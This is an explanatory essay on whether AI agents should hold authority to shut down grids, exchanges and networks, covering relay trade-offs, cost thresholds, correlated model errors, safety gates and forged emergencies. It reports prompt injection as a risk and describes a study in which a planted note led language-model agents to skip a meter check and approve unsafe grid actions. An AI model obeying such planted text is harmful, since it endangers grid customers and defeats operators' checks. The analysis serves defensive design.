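# When an AI agent may shut down shared infrastructure in an emergency

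## What an emergency shutdown is, and what machines may already stop

An emergency shutdown of shared infrastructure, or *halt*, is a deliberate stop of all or part of a system to prevent greater harm. Shared infrastructure means systems that many parties depend on and none can quickly replace, such as stock exchanges, power grids and the backbone networks that carry internet traffic. A halt always does some damage, because investors cannot sell, homes lose power or websites go offline. It makes sense only when carrying on would do more damage. Automatic devices already order halts every day without human approval. The open question is when an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out actions by itself, should have *halting authority*, which is both the permission and the technical ability to order a halt. Such an agent might run on a large language model, the technology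 behind chatbots, or on a control policy that a computer learned by practising on a simulated grid.

The question comes up now partly because of speed. The failure of one line or generator can endanger a grid before anybody in the control room has time to act, so engineers build the response into the equipment. Some newer customers make the problem worse. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has seen very large electricity users cut their demand, or swing it rapidly up and down, within seconds. Operators then have almost no chance to respond in real time, according to *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* lists data centres, cryptocurrency mines and other industrial sites as the users involved.

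AI agents are also starting to be used where people make these decisions. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators as events unfold. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40 percent of business applications would contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent a year earlier. New York regulators are auditing how the state's utilities use AI and see a risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

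### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever controls the shutdown can make two kinds of mistake. A *false halt* is stopping the system when there is no emergency, or when there is a real one but stopping the system does not help. A *missed halt* is failing to stop the system when doing so would have prevented greater harm.

Power engineers have a name for avoiding each error. A *protective relay* measures current and voltage and opens a breaker when the readings indicate a fault. It has *dependability* if it acts when it should, and *security* (in a sense unrelated to hacking) if it does not act when it should not. Electropedia's *reliability of protection* (1995), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, includes both in the purpose of protection. Electropedia's *security of protection* (1995) defines security as the probability of having no unwanted operation during a given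 time interval under given conditions, so a security figure means little without the interval and conditions.

The two aims conflict because emergencies and harmless events can produce similar readings. A broken power line lying on dry ground may draw very little current. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) points out that a large switch whose contacts close a moment apart can briefly produce much the same reading on a sensitive relay. A relay sensitive enough to catch every broken line will therefore sometimes *trip*, that is, halt something automatically, because of a switch. The paper, written by employees of the utility National Grid and a relay maker, reports that one kind of sensitive element, set at half an ampere, can respond to faults a thousand miles away on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. Many utilities use it because it clears awkward faults fast, and they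 accept the risk of unwanted trips.

According to a 2007 white paper from the relay maker SEL, no design can maximize both a relay's ability to trip when it should and its ability to avoid tripping when it shouldn't. In practice, utilities alternate between favoring one and the other. After a relay misses a fault, engineers make it more sensitive. If the line later trips when it should not have, perhaps after several years without trouble, they face pressure to undo the change.

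Adding measurements can partly ease the trade-off between sensitivity and false trips. Pond and colleagues suggest that a sensitive element should trip only if the voltage has dropped as well. They also suggest making it wait five to seven cycles of the alternating current, roughly a tenth of a second on an American grid, so that protection on neighbouring lines can act first. The wait slows the response to the faintest faults, but the voltage check can reduce false trips without losing much sensitivity if real faults pull the voltage down and their lookalikes do not. The best argument for giving an agent a role in shutdowns is similar, because an agent can take in far more than current and voltage.

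### Three kinds of automatic stop

A *market circuit breaker* is an exchange rule that pauses trading when prices move by a set amount. The American rule for the whole stock market stops trading when the S&P 500 share index falls a published percentage below the previous day's close, so any trader can work out the trigger level before the market opens. The rule applies whatever caused the fall, whether a war or a mistyped order.

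A protective relay guards one piece of equipment, such as a transmission line, and acts in a fraction of a second. An engineer sets its reach, which is how far away it can detect a fault. In one widely used scheme that Pond and colleagues describe, the reach is traditionally set to 120 to 150 percent of the line's impedance, a quantity that grows with the line's length. The relay trips only if its partner at the far end has also detected a fault. The engineer can calculate beforehand which breakers should open, given the currents and voltages of a hypothetical fault.

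Some devices on computer networks take themselves out of service. A large website keeps copies of its content at many sites around the world, which all announce the same internet address so that each visitor reaches a nearby one. If a site loses contact with the company's main data centres, it can still accept connections from visitors, but the pages they request will hang. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list for network operators describes the usual remedy. The site's name servers, which direct visitors to the right machine, keep checking whether they can reach a data centre. If they can't, they stop announcing the shared address, and ordinary internet routing sends visitors to the next-best site.

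In 2021, Facebook's name servers lost contact with the company's data centres and followed a rule to withdraw their addresses when this happened. Communications of the ACM recounts that the servers became impossible to find, although they were still running. Withdrawal helps visitors only if a healthy site remains to receive them, and none did, so this was a false halt even though the emergency was real.

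All three devices apply a rule written in advance to a few measurements. The same readings trigger the same action until a person changes the setting, so engineers can test a relay on a bench and traders can plan around a circuit breaker. A predictable rule can still be wrong, as when Facebook's servers worked as designed in a situation where that was useless. Rules often go wrong because they rely on too few measurements. Another contributor to the NANOG mailing list warns against judging a network's health by whether a single outside server, such as one of Google's, replies. If Google has a routing problem, site after site needlessly turns traffic away, and the load piles up on the sites that were slowest to react.

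### What changes when an agent decides

An agent might have done better than Facebook's health check. It could have checked the other sites, found that all of them had lost contact together, and concluded that withdrawing would leave visitors with no site to reach, all without a rule written beforehand for that situation. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, a system coordinated by language models, gives some idea of the range of tasks such agents are designed for. One agent schedules power production, while another pulls in weather forecasts, simulates a hurricane, and looks for equipment that could fail and ways outages might spread. Agents' test results are more mixed than such descriptions suggest. Rojas and colleagues tested an agent on 39 cases in which the loss of equipment caused trouble on a grid model. It repaired 17 of them and cut the total number of violated limits by 52.3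 percent, which would help an engineer but leaves 22 cases unrepaired.

Because of this flexibility, nobody can look up the agent's threshold for ordering a halt the way they can look up a relay's setting in a file. The threshold depends on an enormous number of learned values and on how the situation is presented to the agent. Asking the agent for its reasons is of limited help because, as Rojas and colleagues note, a language model presents wrong figures as confidently as right ones. According to guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, engineers usually build some randomness into these models. The same readings could therefore lead an agent to order a halt one day but not the next.

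The threshold can also move. A new version of the model may react differently to a situation that the old version handled well, and even an unchanged model can lose accuracy as the plant around it changes. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) notes that some models keep learning from new data, so their outputs change while they are in use. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of electricity transmission and distribution, describes how a system can learn from oper ​ators' feedback meant to calm brief disturbances and shift its control away from settings that would hold up in a crisis. This resembles the utilities' old swing between dependability and security, but here no engineer has recorded a new setting.

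False measurements can fool both relays and AI agents. Stewart and colleagues warn that tampered frequency data could make an autonomous controller split a grid for no reason. Unlike a relay, an agent built on a language model also reads text, such as repair tickets, alerts, emails and perhaps web pages. It may treat a sentence that an attacker plants there as an instruction. Security specialists call this *prompt injection*, and CISA and ASD's ACSC list it among the risks of putting AI into industrial systems.

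These weaknesses do not affect every agent equally. A control policy learned in simulation need not read any text, and once its designers freeze its learned values, they can make it give the same output for the same input. But its shutdown threshold is still implicit in those values, so engineers have to find it by testing.

Rojas and colleagues propose a system in which the language model plans the work and explains the result, trusted engineering software does the calculations, and a verification gate checks each figure against physical and operating limits before an operator sees it. GridMind works similarly. This approach protects well against invented numbers but helps less with the decision to halt, because a correct calculation of which lines will overload doesn't settle whether to black out a district to save them.

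Refusing to use agents also has drawbacks. Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of both choices on the same scale. They rate doing without autonomous grid control as "moderate", because they expect human reasoning alone to struggle as grids grow more complex, and they put a compromised autonomous controller in the most severe band. The ratings cover how bad each outcome would be, not how likely it is, so they can't settle whether to use agents, but they do give a reason to hand over authority in steps.

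### Four degrees of authority

| Degree | What the agent does | If no human responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends a halt, which a human decides on and carries out | No halt |
| Prepare | Works out the exact commands and waits for approval | No halt |
| Order subject to veto | Announces the halt and carries it out after a set delay unless a human cancels it | The halt goes ahead |
| Order alone | Carries out the halt at once | The halt has already happened |

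The biggest step is from preparing a halt, which an operator must approve, to ordering one that an operator can veto. After that step, the halt goes ahead if the operator is asleep, overloaded or cut off and doesn't respond. Operators also need time to use a veto. Where a large load can disappear within seconds, an agent that must wait for a veto may act too late, and one that waits only a second is in practice acting alone.

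Public accounts of AI in infrastructure mostly describe systems that advise people. Argonne's researchers have tested GridMind on standard grid models and present it as a co-pilot for operators, not a replacement. Southern California Edison, a large utility, has moved closer to daily use, though not to letting AI shut anything down. Stewart and colleagues report that engineers in its network operations centre use a chatbot, Orca, to look up devices and troubleshoot tickets. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe predictive models that warn operators of failing equipment in industrial plants. The agencies place language models mainly in business networks, away from the machinery.

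There is less evidence for the second degree. The agent that Rojas and colleagues tested works out changes to a grid, which is a kind of preparation, but it prepares repairs on a model of the grid and has no live breaker to open. Stewart and colleagues recommend human supervision for any AI that controls a transmission breaker, but their recommendation doesn't show that any such AI is in use. None of these works describes an agent in service that orders halts subject to a veto.

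In finance, the Bank of England wrote in April 2025 that agentic systems were not yet widespread and that autonomous AI trading models did not appear to be in widespread production. This may be out of date because the field changes quickly, and it concerns trading rather than the power to stop an exchange.

Fixed rules have operated at the fourth degree for decades, and small learned models may be getting close to it. CISA and ASD's ACSC mention industrial controllers that run lightweight models for jobs such as detecting local anomalies and keeping equipment in a known safe state. Stewart and colleagues write that grid operators already use AI to isolate faults, though their source is an article on a software company's website. They also list Google's Tapestry project under autonomous grid control, citing the project's front page. Neither source shows that a learned model is tripping live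 lines on its own. As of late 2026, none of these accounts documents a language-model agent that halts shared infrastructure on its own, though a company could be running one without having announced it.

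## What evidence justifies a halt

The decision to halt a system has to be based on how likely an emergency is, because by the time one is certain, much of the damage has usually happened. An agent with authority to halt the system therefore needs a rule for how likely an emergency must be before it does so. The right threshold depends on how much harm would come from halting unnecessarily and from failing to halt in a real emergency.

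### The cost threshold

Call the cost of a false halt *C*. Call the net loss that a needed halt prevents *L*, meaning the damage it avoids minus the damage it does itself. If the probability of an emergency is *p*, a halt saves *L* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it pays when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose *L* is 20 times *C*. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. An operator who follows the rule will stop the system even when an emergency is unlikely, and will accept up to 20 false halts for each needed one, because a needed halt prevents as much loss as 20 false halts cause. Most halts ordered near the threshold will turn out to be unnecessary, so they will look like mistakes when judged individually.

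Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which assigns a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the patient is sick and whether the doctor treats. The harm of treatment is the difference in value between treating and not treating a healthy patient, and the benefit is the same difference for a sick patient. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). This equals harm/(harm + benefit), which is *C*/(*C* + *L*) with harm as *C* and benefit as *L*.

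Earthquake warning is closer to the infrastructure case. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* counts two costs to the user of a warning system: the cost of the protective action for every alert, correct or false, and the damage that the action would have prevented for every missed earthquake. Since the user pays for the action even when the alert is correct, *L* is the preventable damage minus the cost of the action. The threshold is then the cost of the action divided by the damage it can prevent, so an action that costs 1 percent of that damage is worth taking at a probability of 1 percent.

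For a halt, *p* has to be the probability of an emergency *that a halt would help*. When Facebook's name servers lost their connection in 2021, that was good evidence of a real emergency. But withdrawing their addresses could not help anyone, so *L* was zero, the threshold was 100 percent, and no amount of evidence about the lost connection could have justified the withdrawal.

The formula also needs *C* and *L* in the same units, and no instrument measures them. A trading pause hurts investors who need to sell and may protect others who would have sold in a panic. In load shedding, where some electricity customers are disconnected so that the rest of the grid survives, the customers who lose power bear all the harm. The people who run and regulate the system should decide how to weigh one group's loss against another's. The threshold is about 17 percent if *L* is 5 times *C*, and about 1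 percent if *L* is 100 times *C*. If nobody chooses a ratio, an agent will still act on one implied by its learned values.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting for another reading. Waiting makes sense if the new reading could change the decision and little damage occurs in the meantime. It may make no sense on a grid that is collapsing within seconds, and waiting for a person takes even longer.

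### What a single alarm is worth

The probability that an alarm signals a real emergency depends on how rare emergencies are as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose a system has an emergency in 1 of every 100,000 five-minute windows. A year contains about 105,000 such windows, so the system has about one emergency a year. Suppose also that it has a detector most engineers would be glad to have, one that catches 99 percent of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of quiet windows.

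Over a year the detector raises about 105 false alarms and one real one, so the probability of an emergency when it sounds is only about 1 percent. The detector's 99 percent is the chance of an alarm given an emergency, not the chance that an alarm is right. Quiet windows far outnumber emergencies, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

With *L* at 20 times *C*, 1 percent is well below the 4.8 percent threshold, so this alarm alone doesn't justify a halt. An operator who halted on every alarm would lose 105*C* a year on false halts to save about 21*C*. The alarm would be enough by itself only if a needed halt prevented more than about 101 times the loss a false one causes.

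One option is to use a stricter detector. If it still caught 99 percent of emergencies, its alarm would justify a halt only if false alarms fell to about 0.02 percent of quiet windows, or 21 a year. But because of the trade-off between dependability and security, a stricter detector usually misses more emergencies.

The better way is to add a second detector whose errors are independent of the first one's. It would wrongly confirm only one false alarm in a thousand, or about one every ten years, while confirming 99 percent of the real ones. An alarm is 990 times as likely in an emergency as in a quiet window, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an emergency by 990. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000, rise to 1 to 101 after one alarm, and reach nearly 10 to 1 after two, which is a probability of about 91 percent. However, requiring both alarms raises the share of emergencies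 missed from 1 percent to 2 percent.

All of this holds only if the detectors are independent. If the second detector reads the same faulty sensor as the first, any false alarm the sensor causes in one will also occur in the other, and the probability of an emergency stays at about 1 percent however many such detectors sound. Reading the same detector again five minutes later helps only if whatever caused the false alarm has gone away by then.

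Two detectors provide much weaker evidence if even a small share of their false alarms have a common cause. If that share is a tenth of each detector's false alarms, both will sound falsely at the same time about 11 times a year instead of once a decade, and the probability of an emergency when both sound drops from 91 percent to about 9 percent. If the share is a fifth, the probability falls just below 4.8 percent, which is too low for even a double alarm to justify a halt. An agent's extra inputs are therefore worth little if they all come through the same gateway or database.

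### Two out of three

When requiring both of two alarms would miss too many emergencies, engineers often use three channels and halt when at least two raise an alarm. One faulty channel then can't cause or prevent a halt by itself. If each channel errs independently with probability *q*, the vote is wrong when two or three channels err, which has probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3*q*² − 2*q*³. At *q* = 1 percent, the vote is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time.

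A *common-cause failure* occurs when several checks fail together because they share a part, a data source or a design. If a tenth of each channel's errors are common to all three, the vote is wrong at least 0.1 percent of the time. The remaining, independent errors add about 0.02 percent, for a total of about 0.12 percent. That is about four times the figure for independent channels, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the shared errors.

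Here is what the different arrangements would do in the running example, where a single detector misses 1 percent of emergencies and raises false alarms in 0.1 percent of quiet windows:

| Halt when | False halts per year | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| The only detector sounds | 105 | 1% |
| Either of two independent detectors sounds | 210 | 0.01% |
| Both of two independent detectors sound | 0.1 | 2% |
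| Two of three independent detectors sound | 0.3 | 0.03% |
| Two of three sound, with a tenth of errors shared | 11 | 0.12% |

Voting among three independent detectors causes about one false halt every three years and misses hardly any emergencies. If the detectors share a tenth of their false alarms, false halts rise to 11 a year. Adding more detectors of the same kind wouldn't reduce that by much, because they would share those false alarms too.

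*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this model, which reliability engineers call the beta-factor model, to AI systems that check other AI systems. In its example, each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults, so two independent reviewers both miss a fault 1 percent of the time. If more than 1 percent of faults escape every reviewer built on the same AI model, adding one reviewer built on something different catches more faults than adding any number of copies.

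The component that counts the votes can also fail, and all the channels share it. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analysed an illustrative set of redundant AI agents with a fallible voter. Once the voter failed 5 percent of the time, the system did no better than its middle-ranked agent alone, even under the most favourable assumptions about the agents. An operator who runs three agents but counts their votes with one hastily written script may therefore gain very little reliability.

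### Several copies of one model

Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer makes an AI agent's decision to halt more trustworthy by removing random mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) suggests how much of the error is of the second sort. The study had language models stand in for individual voters and ran each case five times. A Claude model gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, and a Llama model did so for 84 to 90 percent. Five runs did no better than one on the study's main measure, the error for the worst-served group of voters. If the runs had made independent errors, the error rate would have shrunk exponentially with the number of runs. Three copies of a model this consistent would nearly always agree on whether to halt, but their agreement would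 be very little evidence that they were right.

Even a modest correlation between attempts limits how much majority voting can reduce errors. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a model that gets 5.5 percent of ledger transactions wrong, with a correlation of 0.12 between repeated attempts. Under the simplest statistical model of shared errors, the majority's failure rate stays above about 0.7 percent however many attempts the model makes. Voting among copies can still reduce errors about eightfold, but in the running example a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent would mean more than 700 false halts a year.

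Models from different companies do somewhat better, but they share more mistakes than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs, which suggests that progress may not solve the problem. The models in that study are now old, but a newer paper had similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that the panel provided about as much information as two independent votes. Using more than five judges added almost nothing.

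A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5 percent right. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it, often by agreeing on the same attractive wrong option.

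These tests all involve questions and judgments, and none involves a halt. An experiment with computer programs is a little closer to that situation. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 programmers independently write software that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The human programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents using 23 different models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. When they ran these programs on a million random inputs, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometric error, drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest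 circle that encloses them.

Voting still helped a good deal by protecting against the occasional bad program. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But at least one group in twenty failed on exactly 419 inputs, apparently because two of its three programs shared a widespread mistake, which voting could not correct.

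### A different model or different data

An operator with the budget for one extra check can either have a different model examine the same data or have the same model examine different data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these options directly in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*. Their agents proposed changes to computer systems, such as restarting a job, altering access rights or applying a database update. A change went through only if two checks approved it. In most scenarios, the researchers made some of the data stale or incomplete. The table gives the percentage of unsafe proposals that both checks approved.

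| Extra check | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data source cut the error by about 40 percentage points, and changing the model cut it by about 11. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority let through as many unsafe changes as asking it once. The benefit of the independent source disappeared when that source was also out of date. In scenarios where every source was out of date, even a different model with its own source approved 41 percent of unsafe proposals.

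These were small models running on a laptop, and the result didn't hold for questions about financial tables, where the checking models were too weak to benefit from better data. One rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more wrong answers when it had the correct table. So the percentages aren't a reliable guide to a stronger model or a different system. The ranking of the two remedies is more believable, because Zheng and colleagues got the same ranking with simple rule-based checkers designed to make independent errors.

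In another of their tests, the system's state shifted between the last check and the action. Every arrangement that relied only on earlier checks made the same twelve unsafe changes, because all the evidence, however independent, was out of date by then. A guard that tested every condition at the moment of the change made no unsafe changes in 216 trials. Similarly, after an agent decides to disconnect a district, a relay elsewhere may clear the fault before the order takes effect, so the system should recheck the reason for a halt as it carries the halt out.

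### When the gate has the wrong picture of the grid

A *safety gate* is a separate program that tests an agent's proposed action and can refuse it. Two studies from 2026 built such gates for agents on power grids, and together they show how much a gate's usefulness depends on accurate information.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) puts a gate between an agent and a standard test grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. The agent may ask to change a generator's output, open a line or disconnect load. The gate simulates the result and releases the command only if the network stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and the amount of disconnected load stays under a cap. Otherwise, it blocks the command and refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller. The gate also keeps a tamper-evident log. The check takes less than a millisecond on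 a grid this small.

The test used a random program, not a language model, to stand in for an agent under attack. In 500 trials, the program made 421 unsafe proposals. The gate released none of them, while a filter that looked for suspicious wording in the agent's instructions let through 210. The gate's result is weaker than it sounds, as Rafy points out, because the gate's own model of the grid also determined which proposals counted as unsafe. The result shows that the software applies its rule correctly, but it can't show that the rule matches a real grid.

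Rafy therefore tested the gate with deliberate errors in the model. When demand at each point differed from the measurements by up to 20 percent, the gate accepted 5.6 percent of unsafe actions. When the lines could carry 20 percent less than the model assumed, it accepted 30 percent, and even with a 5 percent error in the line ratings, it accepted 10 percent. The demand errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out, while the rating errors all went the same way.

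The design has a further gap for halts. The gate checks whether the grid would be within its limits after the action, but not whether the action is necessary. It would therefore allow a needless blackout of a few streets, provided the blackout stayed under the cap on disconnected load. In a real emergency, it could also refuse a command that would help. If a line is badly overloaded and shedding load would relieve it only partly, the grid would still be outside its limits afterwards, so the gate would refuse the command. The test with wrong ratings did not cover such cases, because Rafy excluded trials in which the grid was already in an unsafe state. Refusal is the cautious choice for most actions, but refusing a halt may cause a missed halt, which in the running example is as bad as 20 false ones.

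### Evidence the agent doesn't share

Rafy's gate failed when its model was wrong by accident. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied deliberately falsified data in a simulated local network with 26 solar installations. The operator holds back some of their output to keep the voltage from rising too high, and an agent asks for permission to release it. Xia generated 1,654 cases in which granting the request would bring the voltage to just under or just over the legal limit.

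An ordinary gate estimates the state of the network from the same data the agent uses, runs standard tests for bad measurements, and simulates the request. When the data was accurate, the gate approved only 3 percent of unsafe requests. When data from the solar installations was falsified, it approved 95 percent. Asking the same installations for fresh readings made practically no difference (94 percent), because the attacker controlled those readings too. With a stricter safety margin of 1 percent, the gate still approved 22 percent of unsafe requests and rejected every safe one.

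Xia's alternative checks the request again using readings from up to four customers' electricity meters, which report through a separate channel. Under the same attack, it approved 3.1 percent of unsafe requests. It also rejected 22 percent of safe requests when the data had not been falsified. Most of these wrongly rejected requests were within half a percent of the limit, where a small meter error can change the result. Further from the limit, the meter check hardly ever rejected a safe request.

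How the gate used the independent readings mattered almost as much as having them. When it only checked whether the meters roughly agreed with the existing estimate, 58 percent of unsafe requests still got through, because the attacker could keep the discrepancy small enough to look like ordinary meter error. Mixing the readings into the estimate also worked poorly, because many false readings outweighed the four honest ones. A direct check worked better. It starts from the voltage on the meter, adds the rise that the request should cause, and refuses if the total is over the limit. With both gates set to be about equally strict, the mixing method approved 32 percent of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8 percent. An independent reading therefore has to be able to overrule the shared estimate of the grid, not just be averaged into it.

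The improved gate still let through 20 percent of unsafe requests when Xia allowed the attacker to adapt to it, even after Xia had closed one gap that this exposed. The gate that mixed the meter readings into its estimate let through 78 percent. Record-keeping mistakes also caused failures. When the utility's records put a solar installation on the wrong one of the three phases, the wires that carry alternating current to customers, the ordinary gate approved 42 percent of unsafe requests and the improved one 12 percent. The meters couldn't fully expose the mistake because the gate used the same faulty records to determine which phase each meter was on, so evidence that is independent of one kind of failure can still depend on another.

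Xia also put language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) in the role of the agent, with access to the meters and no gate. They did better than the ordinary gate. They read the meters in 89 to 100 percent of episodes without being told to, and when only the data was falsified, none approved an unsafe request in full. But a planted note discouraging the check led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests and Sonnet to approve one. These results are decent evidence that a current model will look for independent data when it has access to some. The effect of the note is also a reason to put the check in a program outside the agent, where a note can't prevent it.

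Xia's study is about permission to export solar power, and its percentages can't be applied to shutdowns. A refusal there does little harm because it only leaves some solar panels throttled for a while. It would be alarming if a gate for halts rejected 22 percent of justified requests, at least in borderline emergencies. On-demand readings from customers' meters also take minutes, which may be fine for a slow overload but is far too slow for a fault that a relay must clear in a fraction of a second. An agent that has to act that fast needs its independent sensors connected in advance.

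The structure of the problem does carry over, and so does the remedy. Xia's attacker made a dangerous grid look safe to get an action approved. An attacker could also deceive an agent with halting authority by making a safe grid look dangerous, and the gate would again agree with the agent because both rely on the same false data. The remedy is for the gate to get at least one reading from a source that it chooses itself, that the agent doesn't use, and that the same failure or intruder can't reach.

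### Forged emergencies

Fake evidence of an emergency can stop trains. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a picture spread on social media that appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected the structure, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The picture was fake, probably made with AI. The bridge was undamaged, and 32 services ran late.

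This was a false halt, but it was probably the right decision. Halting delayed trains for a night, while not halting risked putting a train on a broken bridge. If the second outcome was a thousand times worse, a halt was justified once the chance of damage exceeded about 0.1 percent, and a believable picture just after a real earthquake easily meets that threshold. The transport minister, Lord Hendy, defended the response in a written answer that Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) reproduces. He explained that Network Rail treats such a picture like a phone call from a member of the public, slowing or stopping trains at once while it checks drivers' reports, cameras and sensors on the structure. AI and public reports are useful, he wrote, "but they do not replace evidence". Network Rail still stopped the trains because of the picture, and used the better evidence to justify restarting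 them.

In Taiwan, the false signal came through the railway's own radio network. On the night of 5 April 2026, the high-speed line's control centre received an alarm that seemed to come from a maintenance worker's handset, and three trains made emergency stops. Taipei Times (2026) reports that service resumed 20 minutes later, after inspections. The company found all its handsets in place and went to the police. Prosecutors suspect that a 23-year-old student accessed the radio network without permission, but a court has yet to decide the case. A message on an internal channel is more credible than a picture on social media, so an intruder who reaches such a channel can cause a halt with less supporting evidence.

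An AI agent could make it harder or easier to cause a halt with forged evidence. It can check a picture of a broken bridge against data from a dozen cameras and sensors faster than a duty officer can, and it might have let the trains in Lancaster run again within minutes. But it also reads more kinds of material than a relay does, which gives forgers more ways to deceive it.

Someone who can forge an emergency can cause a shutdown even if the agent weighs the evidence correctly. In the running example, suppose an intruder can set off both independent detectors and does so once a year. The two now sound together about twice a year, once for a real emergency and once for a forged one, so the probability that a double alarm means a real emergency is about 48 percent. That is still ten times the threshold, so the operator should keep halting even after learning about the intruder, and should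 stop trusting the double alarm only when forgeries exceed about 20 a year. A low threshold is sensible when emergencies are terrible, but it also means that forged evidence doesn't have to be very convincing to trigger a halt.

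## How much to shut down: lessons from power grid protection

A halt based on mistaken or forged evidence does less harm if it shuts down less. Size also affects how much evidence a halt needs, because a halt is justified only if the probability of the emergency is at least the cost of the halt divided by the damage it can prevent. Suppose a total blackout would cost 100 units. If cutting off 5 percent of demand costs 1 unit and would prevent the blackout, it is worth doing when the probability of a blackout is at least 1 percent. If cutting off 60 percent would also prevent it but costs 12 units, the threshold is 12 percent. But if the small cut would prevent only one blackout in twenty, its threshold rises to 20 percent, and the large cut becomes easier to justify. Power engineers have a lot of experience with this problem, including some expensive failures.

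### How a distance relay picks the nearest breaker

The most common protective relay on transmission lines is the *distance relay*, which is installed at each end of a line and estimates how far away a fault is. It divides the voltage it measures by the current to get the *apparent impedance* in ohms. During a short circuit, the current runs along the wire to the fault, so a lower apparent impedance means the fault is nearer.

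The relay then compares the result with its settings for three zones. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the North American blackout of 2003, describes the usual arrangement. The last column of the table applies it to an imaginary line with an impedance of 40 ohms.

| Zone | Typical reach | Delay before tripping | Reach on a 40-ohm line |
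|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 percent of the line | None | 32 ohms |
| 2 | The whole line and slightly beyond | A fraction of a second | 48 ohms |
| 3 | Well beyond the end of the line | 1 to 2 seconds | 80 ohms |

Suppose a tree touches this line 38 ohms from the western relay and 2 ohms from the eastern relay. The fault is in the eastern relay's zone 1, so that relay opens its breaker immediately. The fault is in the western relay's zone 2. Small measurement errors make it impossible to tell, this close to the end of the line, whether the fault is on this line or just past it, so the western relay waits briefly before opening its breaker. The line is then disconnected at both ends, and the rest of the grid keeps running.

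If the tree is instead 42 ohms from the western end, it is on the next line. The relay at the start of that line is 2 ohms away and trips immediately. The current then drops, and the western relay resets before its delay runs out. The western relay trips only if the breaker on the next line has stuck, in which case losing a larger area is better than leaving the fault connected. The delays let the nearest breaker open first without the relays exchanging messages.

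### When a heavy load looks like a fault

A distance relay can also trip when no line currently has a fault. A 345-kilovolt line has about 199 kilovolts on each of its three phases. Ignoring phase angle for simplicity, the apparent impedance at a current of 1,000 amperes is 199,000 / 1,000 = 199 ohms, far outside an 80-ohm zone 3. If other lines have failed and been disconnected, this line might carry 2,500 amperes while its voltage sags to 179 kilovolts. The relay then calculates 179,000 / 2,500, or about 72 ohms, which is inside zone 3. If that lasts for a second or two, the relay trips a healthy line.

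A reach set in ohms effectively limits current, and the limit gets stricter as the voltage falls. With the 80-ohm setting, the relay trips at about 2,490 amperes at normal voltage, but at about 2,240 amperes at 179 kilovolts. A grid under stress tends to have heavy currents and low voltages together, so the relay is most likely to disconnect a healthy line when the grid most needs it.

Real relays also use the phase angle between voltage and current, which normally helps to tell loads from faults, but it did not help enough on 14 August 2003. Lines in north-east Ohio had been failing since 15:05, the first of them after touching untrimmed trees, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57, a zone 3 relay tripped the Sammis-Star line, which carried power into northern Ohio from the south-east. According to the Task Force, there was no fault. The line was loaded above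 its emergency rating, its voltage was low, and its flow of *reactive power* was almost ten times higher than earlier in the day. Reactive power is the part of the flow that moves back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields, and a large share of it makes a load look more like a fault.

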